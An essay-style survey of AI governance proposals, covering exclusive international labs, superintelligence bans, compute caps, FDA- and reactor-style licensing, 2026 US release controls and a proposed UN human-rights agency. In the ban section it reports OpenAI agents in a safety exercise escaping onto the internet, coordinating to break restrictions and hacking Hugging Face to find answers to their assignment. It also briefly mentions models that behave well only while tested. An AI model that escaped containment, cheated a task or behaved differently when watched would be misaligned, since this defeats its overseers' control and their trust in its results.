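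An exclusive laboratory would be the only one allowed to do its kind of research. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes two proposals of this type. Ian Hogarth, an investor who went on to chair the UK's AI Safety Institute, suggested an "island", a highly secure facility where a joint international team would research superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said that a CERN for AI would be the best path for the last few years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas. Wasil interprets both proposals as making research on AGI or superintelligence illegal anywhere else. Andrea Miotti's plan for a single secure facility, which Maas and Villalobos catalogue, has the same structure.

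Exclusivity matters because it removes the pressure to race. Stafford and colleagues, whose model of technology races Hatz reviews, find that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A laboratory without competitors could stop for a year after a bad test, which no company in a race could do without falling behind.

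The exclusive version would still require inspection to find unauthorised projects, which Wasil expects to take significant effort. The consultants of 1946 accepted the same burden, but they could at least assume that bomb material came from a mine. Wasil also thinks that no agreement would last forever, so the monopoly is best understood as a way to gain research time. The joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligent systems safely, depending on relations between the great powers and on technical breakthroughs elsewhere.

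Espionage would shorten that time. Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with wartime security, the key ideas about advanced AI would leak, leaving rival teams close behind. If Ord is right, an island could not rely on secrecy and would need everyone else to be barred from having enough chips to use the leaked ideas.

Belfield's American-led partnership is a compromise between shared and exclusive ownership. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot project, increase their investment in stages, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that such a project would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. It would also allow much tighter security at a few sites. The research organisation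 RAND has defined five security levels, and in 2024 no AI company met the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. But the order of the steps repeats the weakness of the Baruch Plan, because China would receive an offer only after its rivals had pooled their resources.

### Who would control a monopoly

If advanced AI is as powerful as its developers expect, whoever directs the only laboratory allowed to build it could gain a decisive advantage in science, commerce and war. They could also use it to run an economy or watch a population, which the Atomic Development Authority could not have done with enriched uranium from the dangerous factories it would have held. A single laboratory would also leave outsiders with nothing to compare it against. When several companies build similar models, researchers can notice that one company is hiding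 a fault the others have disclosed. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since a laboratory that guards its work against spies also hides it from the public. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such secrecy damages an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

Supporters of a joint project can answer that power over AI is already concentrated. Belfield estimates that international rules need to cover only five to ten companies, because a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars. A body that answers to many governments might look like an improvement over a handful of executives who answer to shareholders. The 1946 planners' idea of spreading the plants around also offers a partial remedy. An AI authority could divide its chips among several countries and require most of them to consent before a large training run.

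These are good replies, but they do not fully answer the objection. Five competing companies can still restrain one another a little, and governments can regulate or break up a company more easily than they can discipline an authority to which they all belong. Dividing the chips would prevent one member from seizing the hardware needed for training, but a member could still steal the finished model, because it is a file that can be copied.

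Under a ban there would be no laboratory, so the question of who controls it would not arise. Miotti's own writing has moved toward a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

### Two weapons bans

States have banned whole classes of weapon before, with very different results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members discuss new science at review conferences, share information voluntarily and consult one another if they suspect a breach. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right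 to inspect the site. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues note.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans a whole class of weapon, but the OPCW checks compliance. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under supervision. Inspectors make routine visits, and a member that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" at as little as 12 hours' notice. Some members have still cheated, most notoriously Syria. But inspectors can present evidence while a violation is recent, whereas under the biological convention it took well over a decade for a defector to reveal one. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need verification as a foundation.

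Both treaties also define what they forbid largely by its purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, and a factory may handle a poisonous chemical to make plastics, as long as the type and quantity fit the peaceful use. Industry therefore lost very little when states signed. Proposals to ban superintelligence can't easily copy this approach, because their supporters fear a system that escapes the control of people with good intentions. They have to define superintelligence itself and forbid it whatever its purpose.

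### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom seek a ban. The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is the most detailed attempt to legislate one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, but it has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

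The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most domains of mental work or is capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power. It would also impose a pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

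According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, work with allies and export controls.

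The sponsors base their case partly on recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents were in a safety exercise and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The incident is evidence of poor containment more than of machines seeking power, but a ban on systems that people cannot control is largely about containment. The sponsors also quote earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems outgrew their safeguards.

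### Defining what is banned

The definition changed while the sponsors were drafting it. Sanders and Casar's summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models arguably already met that test. The bill set a higher threshold, outperforming humans in most domains, but it leaves open how to count domains and which humans to use for comparison.

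The bill also bans "precursors" to superintelligence, to stop developers before they reach it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, including for use inside a company.

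Reason points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that existing models can do both, so the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The magazine also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which is hard on developers because they often learn of a model's abilities late.

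The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities gives the sponsors a partial answer, since a company might be able to keep a model after removing the listed trait. This could work for some traits. But automating AI research is mostly programming and running experiments, and a model without those skills would lose much of its ordinary value. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The narrower bill would also need to define that term carefully, because the current one uses it once without defining it.

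A prohibition can also take the form of "red lines", which forbid particular behaviours or uses without limiting general ability. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Governments can agree on such a list more easily than on a definition of superintelligence, and most of the items would be crimes if a person did them. However, a system may cross a red line before anyone has noticed that it is capable of doing so.

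### Compute caps

A numerical cap on compute avoids the argument over definitions. Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision bans AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter draft in 2025 that would set the limit at 10^24 operations and restrict research that could make the limit ineffective. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times that limit.

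Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe the mechanisms that a cap would need, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". Some would be built into the chips, which might stop working unless their owner renewed a licence, connect only to a fixed set of other chips, or run only approved models. There would also be a worldwide chip register, and production quotas and export controls would limit the number of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base the trigger for a pause on compute rather than on tests of dangerous abilities, because tests can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to test for. They acknowledge that some of the hardware does not exist yet and that political will may be lacking.

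A fixed cap also gets weaker every year. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. To hold performance at the same level, the cap would have to fall at the same rate:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

C₀ is the original cap and t is the number of months since states agreed on it. A cap of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10^24 after two years and to 1.6 × 10^23 after four, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Although the estimate is rough, it shows why a ban that starts with a few giant data centres would gradually have to cover much smaller ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. States would have to give the panel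 authority to change the limit itself, because a limit that needed every member's consent for each change would soon be out of date.

### What a ban would cost

Few in the chemical industry defended chemical weapons, since the industry could make money from other products. A ban on advanced AI would forbid the AI industry's main product and block any benefits it might bring to medicine and science. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, developers could not work on models with as much training compute as GPT-4 until the new department was ready. The bill sets no date for that, and a president who disliked the department could leave it understaffed for years.

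Supporters reply that a delay only postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe would destroy them along with everything else. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Anyone who believes that should accept a long delay. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand may reasonably be more concerned about patients who would die waiting for a treatment, and may doubt that a delay in one country would reduce the danger at all. The disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, and comparing AI with anthrax or nerve gas cannot settle it.

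Many supporters of prohibition do not want it to be permanent. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and others for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Wasil similarly sees the joint laboratory as a way to gain time, but the call does not specify who would do the research that might justify lifting the ban. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently but is more permissive about less capable systems. Once the pause ended, a company could build or sell advanced AI if it had a federal charter, and Cappelletti reports that each advanced system would need federal approval before deployment.

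## Licences before release, as for drugs, aircraft and reactors

The federal approval that Sanders and Casar would require after their pause is a form of licensing, which the United States already applies to medicines, airliners and reactors. Supporters of licensing want the same rule for frontier models. Companies could keep building AI if they could show it was fit to release, and a government could introduce the rule without waiting for a treaty.

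The first argument for licensing is that the developer knows how the model behaved in training and in its own tests, while a regulator starts with almost no information. Under ordinary product law, somebody else has to prove that a product is dangerous, usually after it has hurt people. A licence requires the developer to produce convincing evidence of safety before it can earn anything from the model, which gives it a commercial reason to look for that evidence. Release is also the last point at which a model is easy to control, at least if its weights can be downloaded.

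Licensing would also ease the pressure to race, since every developer would have to wait for its tests. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one defector is enough to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### How a drug gets approved

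Congress shifted the burden of proof to drug makers in two steps. After the deaths of 1937, it required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and kept sending it back as incomplete. By the time the company gave up, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required them to prove that it worked.

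The proof comes in stages. A company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to stop the trials from starting. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tries it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the company must specify in advance what result would count as success. FDA staff then analyse the data themselves and usually reach a decision within a year. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market. The agency can still withdraw a drug later if doctors report serious side effects.

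A regulator could copy the stages for AI fairly easily. It could let a developer release a model to a few vetted testers, then to business customers, and finally to the public, deciding at each step whether to allow the release. The controlled trial is harder to copy because a drug treats a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose. This is one reason Carpenter and Ezell, and the AI Now Institute, are cautious about an "FDA for AI".

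### Type certificates and crash investigations

An aircraft manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The two sides agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, by calculation, ground tests or test flights. If a feature is so new that no rule fits it, the FAA writes a special condition. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion per hour of flight. The factory and each finished aircraft then need separate approvals.

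Much of the knowledge behind aviation rules comes from crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Its job is to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can turn a recommendation into an order that binds every operator of that type of aircraft. The AI laws now in force require developers to report serious incidents, but none creates an investigator separate from the regulator.

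The Boeing 737 MAX showed how certification can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and its specialists did not fully understand a new flight-control program that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators around the world were able to withdraw permission to fly, but did so only after the second crash. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

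### Reactors, risk thresholds and liability

A reactor licence depends on an argument about accidents that have not happened, so it may be the best guide to licensing AI against catastrophes. The operator must show that the plant would survive a set of severe faults. For a new design, the applicant also estimates how likely the worst accidents are. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace each one through the systems that should stop it, and add up the cases in which everything fails:

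F = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Analysts estimate the expected number of core-damaging reactor accidents per year by multiplying the frequency of each starting event by the probability that every safeguard against it then fails, and adding up the results. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, the backup generators fail in one of every thousand outages, and the crew cannot restore cooling in time in a tenth of those cases. This sequence adds 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 in a million per year, to the total. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for new designs is a total below 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage, and below 1 in a million per year for a large release of radioactivity. The legal test, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", is broader, but the estimate is part of the evidence.

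The estimate can be badly wrong if one cause disables several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and the electrical panels that distributed their power. AI safeguards may share this weakness. If a developer uses one model to monitor another and the two were trained similarly, they may fail on the same inputs.

Nuclear law also settles in advance who pays for an accident. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 in the United States, and the Paris and Vienna conventions elsewhere, direct claims to the operator. After a serious accident victims do not have to prove negligence, and under the conventions they cannot sue a company that supplied faulty parts. Operators must carry insurance, which for an American site means $500 million of private cover. If the damage exceeds this, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to a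 total of about $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress decides how to handle any remaining claims. Because they share the cost, reactor owners have a reason to care about one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers, who would bear strict and exclusive but limited liability for catastrophic accidents and would have to insure against them. Insurers would then have money at stake in a developer's safety practices and could charge careless companies more. But they would have to set premiums without a record of past catastrophes, and a large enough disaster would exceed both the insurance and the company's assets. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet its government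 had to rescue the owner of the Fukushima plant. Liability could improve a licensing system, but it can't replace one when the main fear is a loss too large for any company to pay.

### From medicines and reactors to models

Many later proposals build on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023). It argues that rules should cover development as well as sale, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models spread quickly. Regulators would first need safety standards, and then registration and reporting so that they know who is building what. The standards would require a risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. Licensing is the strictest enforcement method the paper considers. The paper reserves it for the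 most dangerous activities, and says that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes a system closer to the FDA's. A foundation model, meaning a general model on which other companies build their products, would need approval at several stages of its life. Developers would have to prove safety at each stage, and their fees would help pay for the regulator. Officials would examine the important evidence directly, with help from independent evaluators. They would also look at the companies that build on the model, because a hospital that adapts it for its own use may create a danger that the original developer never tested for.

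*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on the regulation of nuclear reactors. A regulator would set the maximum acceptable level for each major risk, and a developer would have to show that its activities stay below that level, not just that it found no problems. The evidence could include the model's behaviour in tests, what researchers can see of its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. The developer would also have to address its own security, safety culture and emergency plans. This is the most demanding of the three proposals and the hardest to apply with numbers. Reactor engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and generators, but nobody has comparable records for a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

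### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025, including California's, because Amodei thought regulators did not yet know enough to write good binding rules. In June 2026 he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the danger was now clear enough to justify binding rules, citing the hacking abilities of the company's own Mythos model. The essay compares frontier AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and takes the FAA as its model. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would submit them to third-party tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei thinks AI may later resemble nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

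The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would review it. The framework offers several options for restraining the enforcement agency, such as requiring it to go to court before imposing a penalty or denying it the power to act on its own assessment of a model's risk.

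That last restriction makes the scheme very different from the FDA, whose own scientists judge the evidence. A draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to lawmakers would also leave the decision to a court, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. Evaluators would alert the Commerce Department to a dangerous model within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to convince a federal judge that the model could do catastrophic harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The thresholds for catastrophic harm are much the same as in California's law. A developer could release a model unless a judge stopped it, whereas an airliner needs a type certificate before it can carry passengers.

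In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Stanton quotes the principles at greater length. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block a model's training, internal use or sale through a defined administrative process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety work.

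Extending the plan to internal use brings it closer to reactor licensing, in which the operator needs permission before building anything. It also fills a gap, because a licence that applied only at release might not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke out during an internal exercise in July. But Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

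### The American release controls of 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding which models could go on sale, without a licensing law. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it.

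Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not enforce a ban on foreign nationals alone, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department had used export controls, which normally govern goods and technical information that leave the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives answers but never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to argue that the company has released the technology. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few listed countries, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

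On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and, at the government's request, gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. On 8 July the government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

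In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order had called for, but did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do. After what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. Commentators with other politics agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, included an argument that the order had in practice set up involuntary preapproval. When Conner returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a company that followed it could share models with foreign governments.

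Congress may now take up the question. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and their Senate leaders have called AI legislation a top priority. One of the academics Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any such bill, and thinks it possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override him.

### The objections to licensing

The obvious objection to licensing is delay. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval system, and wants that system to move faster. Developers replace their leading models within months, so even a one-year review would make most of them obsolete before release. But much of a drug's delay comes from trials in people, whereas testers can question a model thousands of times in a day. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to clearance in 12 days, but the public does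 not know what the government tested, so it cannot judge whether the review was good.

RANE, a risk-intelligence company, warns that the controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win customers abroad. A licence requirement binds only companies within the regulator's jurisdiction. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with stricter export controls on chips and better protection against theft. This might preserve an American lead, but it would not stop people from using a dangerous model that a foreign company had already published.

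Licensing could also keep small companies out of the market. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug, and the trials cost far more. Anthropic's thresholds avoid this problem by exempting almost everyone except the largest developers. But they would also exempt a company with modest revenue and research spending, however dangerous its model was. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests adding a threshold based on capability.

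Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff partly because they knew the aircraft best, and an AI regulator would depend on developers for the same reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how to regulate it. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the evaluators remained independent. The company's framework suggests safeguards, such as rating evaluators and assigning the best to developers at random. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government must approve any private evaluators and keep the power to act when they fail. Both organisations would let federal law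 displace state laws on frontier AI only if the federal law was strong, so that incumbents could not use a weak licence to avoid stricter state laws.

The events of 2026 strengthened fears of political misuse. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any agency that can approve models will tend to favour established companies and punish those the government dislikes. The risk is greater for AI because models produce text and images, so control over their release can become control over speech. Londoño thinks the informal system is worse. The government gave Anthropic no public standard to meet, based its order on verbal evidence, and lifted it after private talks. An FDA-style agency would at least have to give reasons, rely on technical grounds and allow appeals.

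Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, so it was natural to suspect retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expresses doubt that security was the real motive and calls the result the worst version of licensing. Conner imagines a president using such power before an election to secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model while refusing it to the Democrats.

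Supporters of licensing reply that all this is an argument for a proper law. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the decision. Londoño also wants Congress to create a statutory regime with clear limits, but regards FDA-style approval as a deeply flawed way to govern AI. They disagree about whether a developer should have to wait for permission. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that any licensing of weights should include protections for free speech, even though courts have not settled whether weights count as speech.

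A licensing statute can make political interference easier to correct, though it does not prevent it. In 2011 the FDA concluded that a morning-after pill was safe to sell without a prescription to women and girls of any age, and the health secretary overruled it. In 2013 a federal judge, who could compare the secretary's decision with the agency's published reasoning, found the decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to allow the sales. The correction took more than a year, which is longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier, so an AI law would need much faster appeals.

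## The Lucerne proposal for a human-rights agency at the UN

Peter Kirchschläger, who teaches theological ethics at the University of Lucerne and directs its Institute of Social Ethics, wants a UN agency to approve AI systems and check whether they respect human rights. Most advocates of licensing instead want a national regulator to approve AI models, and they worry mainly about catastrophes. Kirchschläger proposed his International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) in a 2021 book and set out its design in two articles under the English spelling of his name. The longer is Kirchschlaeger (2024), *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA*, and the shorter, for policymakers, is Kirchschlaeger (2024), *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future*. He bases his argument on what machines lack, and he proposes that the agency be able to punish companies and states.

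### Why he rejects the word "intelligence"

Kirchschläger prefers the term "data-based systems" to "artificial intelligence", and according to Kromp's interview *Peter G. Kirchschläger* (2026), in the Austrian magazine *News*, he now also says "digital systems". He grants that machines can handle enormous amounts of data. But he thinks intelligence lies partly in how someone goes about a task, and that machines can only simulate the emotional and social side of intelligence. He gives the example of a care robot that developers train to cry when a patient cries. They could just as easily train it to slap the patient, and it would do that equally well.

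Kirchschläger considers the lack of moral judgement more serious. A self-driving car might adopt the rule of reaching its destination as fast as possible, even if that meant hurting people, and it could not recognise that the rule was wrong. A human driver can recognise this by asking whether all people, as free and equal persons, could agree to the rule, a test Kirchschläger takes from Kant. Responsibility requires that ability, along with freedom and conscience, so the people who build, sell and use the machine remain responsible. He thinks the word "intelligence" obscures this, as well as how far a system depends on its data and on any bias in them.

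The argument holds even if AI is highly capable, because if a system outperforms scientists but cannot answer for what it does, someone else still must. The car that pursues speed at any cost also resembles the examples researchers use to warn about losing control of AI, and Kirchschläger wants to ban "super-data-based systems" as a threat to humanity's existence. The name probably matters less than he thinks, since the EU's AI Act calls the technology AI and still places its duties on the companies that provide and use it.

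### Human rights as the minimum

If people have to set the limits, they need a standard. Kirchschläger chooses human rights because they protect only what everyone needs to survive and live with dignity, which leaves people free to disagree about the rest. They also apply everywhere, which a standard for a global technology has to do. He thinks human rights help innovation too, since inventors need freedom to think, speak and find information.

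Kirchschläger argues that because human rights are inalienable, so that nobody can give them up or sell them, a company may not even offer to buy someone's privacy. He asks whether anyone would sell a love letter or the family's conversation at dinner. A videoconferencing company would have to find a business model that did not involve collecting and selling its users' data. He also argues that because human rights are indivisible, they all count together and no amount of convenience makes up for violating one. A carmaker could sell a self-driving car with comforts that only rich people can afford, but could not reserve safety for them.

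This view has made him more critical of the AI Act. In the ETH Board's 2023 essay *An AI future worthy of humanity*, he called the draft a step in the right direction and asked for better protection of refugees and easier complaints. A year later, Kirchschläger objected to the whole method of sorting systems by risk. He argued that risk estimates leave room for interpretation, especially when the company that sells a system also assesses it. He thinks people can identify rights violations precisely, both before and after they happen.

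### From rights to binding rules

Kirchschläger sorts existing efforts to govern AI into "sermons" (declarations and voluntary principles), "locals" (national and regional laws) and "international players" (proposals modelled on the IPCC or ICAO). He concludes that none of them forces technology companies to change practices that violate human rights, lets anyone stop such practices, or holds the violators to account. That is unfair to the EU's AI Act, which bans some practices and lets regulators fine companies. His objection to the Act's limited reach is better, because a European law does little for people in countries without a similar law.

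Kirchschläger does not think voluntary promises are enough either. In Kathpress' *Ethiker Kirchschläger*, an interview with the Austrian Catholic news agency in November 2026, he accused technology companies of "ethics-washing", meaning that they advertise their ethics without changing what they do. He cited internal discussions at Meta which, he said, showed that the company knew its platforms harmed young people and did nothing about it. Kirchschlaeger, *Steps Towards “Responsible” and Human-Centered “AI”*, asks companies to bring ethics into research from the start. But he thinks power also needs an outside check, and that the market has never solved such problems alone.

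Binding rules need a body that can inspect and punish. He rules out the IPCC as a model because it has no legal authority, and ICAO because aviation is a self-contained industry, while AI is used across all industries. He chooses the IAEA as his model, calling it an "institution with teeth".

### The agency's powers compared with the IAEA's

The IDA's statute would contain 30 principles. The first two require every system to respect human rights and serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Others require systems to be transparent, explainable, auditable and predictable, and to have an "emergency button". Seven principles ban lethal automated weapons, surveillance that violates human rights, social scoring, systems that undermine democracy or support dictatorships, and super-data-based systems (along with anything that prepares the way for them).

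| | IDA | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cooperation | A platform for states, companies and civil society | Helps member states with peaceful nuclear technology |
| Membership | States and non-state actors, including companies, that ratify the statute | States only |
| Research | Can permit or prohibit projects | No general power; national regulators license nuclear research |
| Market access | Decides whether a system can go on sale | None; it approves designs only in projects it assists |
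| Inspection | Access at all times to places, data and staff | The same access under its statute; agreements under the NPT limit routine visits |
| Reports | Members report on human rights, peace and sustainability | States report their nuclear material and plant designs |
| Stopping a violation | Can call for the disconnection and deactivation of a system | Can ask for its materials back, but cannot order a plant to shut down |
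| Penalties | Fines in proportion to a state's budget or a company's pre-tax profit; suspension of membership rights | Loss of assistance; suspension of membership rights; no fines |
| Referral | UN member states, Security Council and General Assembly | Its own members, Security Council and General Assembly |
| Leadership | The UN General Assembly elects the Director General, the Board and the enforcement committees | The Board appoints the Director General with the approval of the member states |

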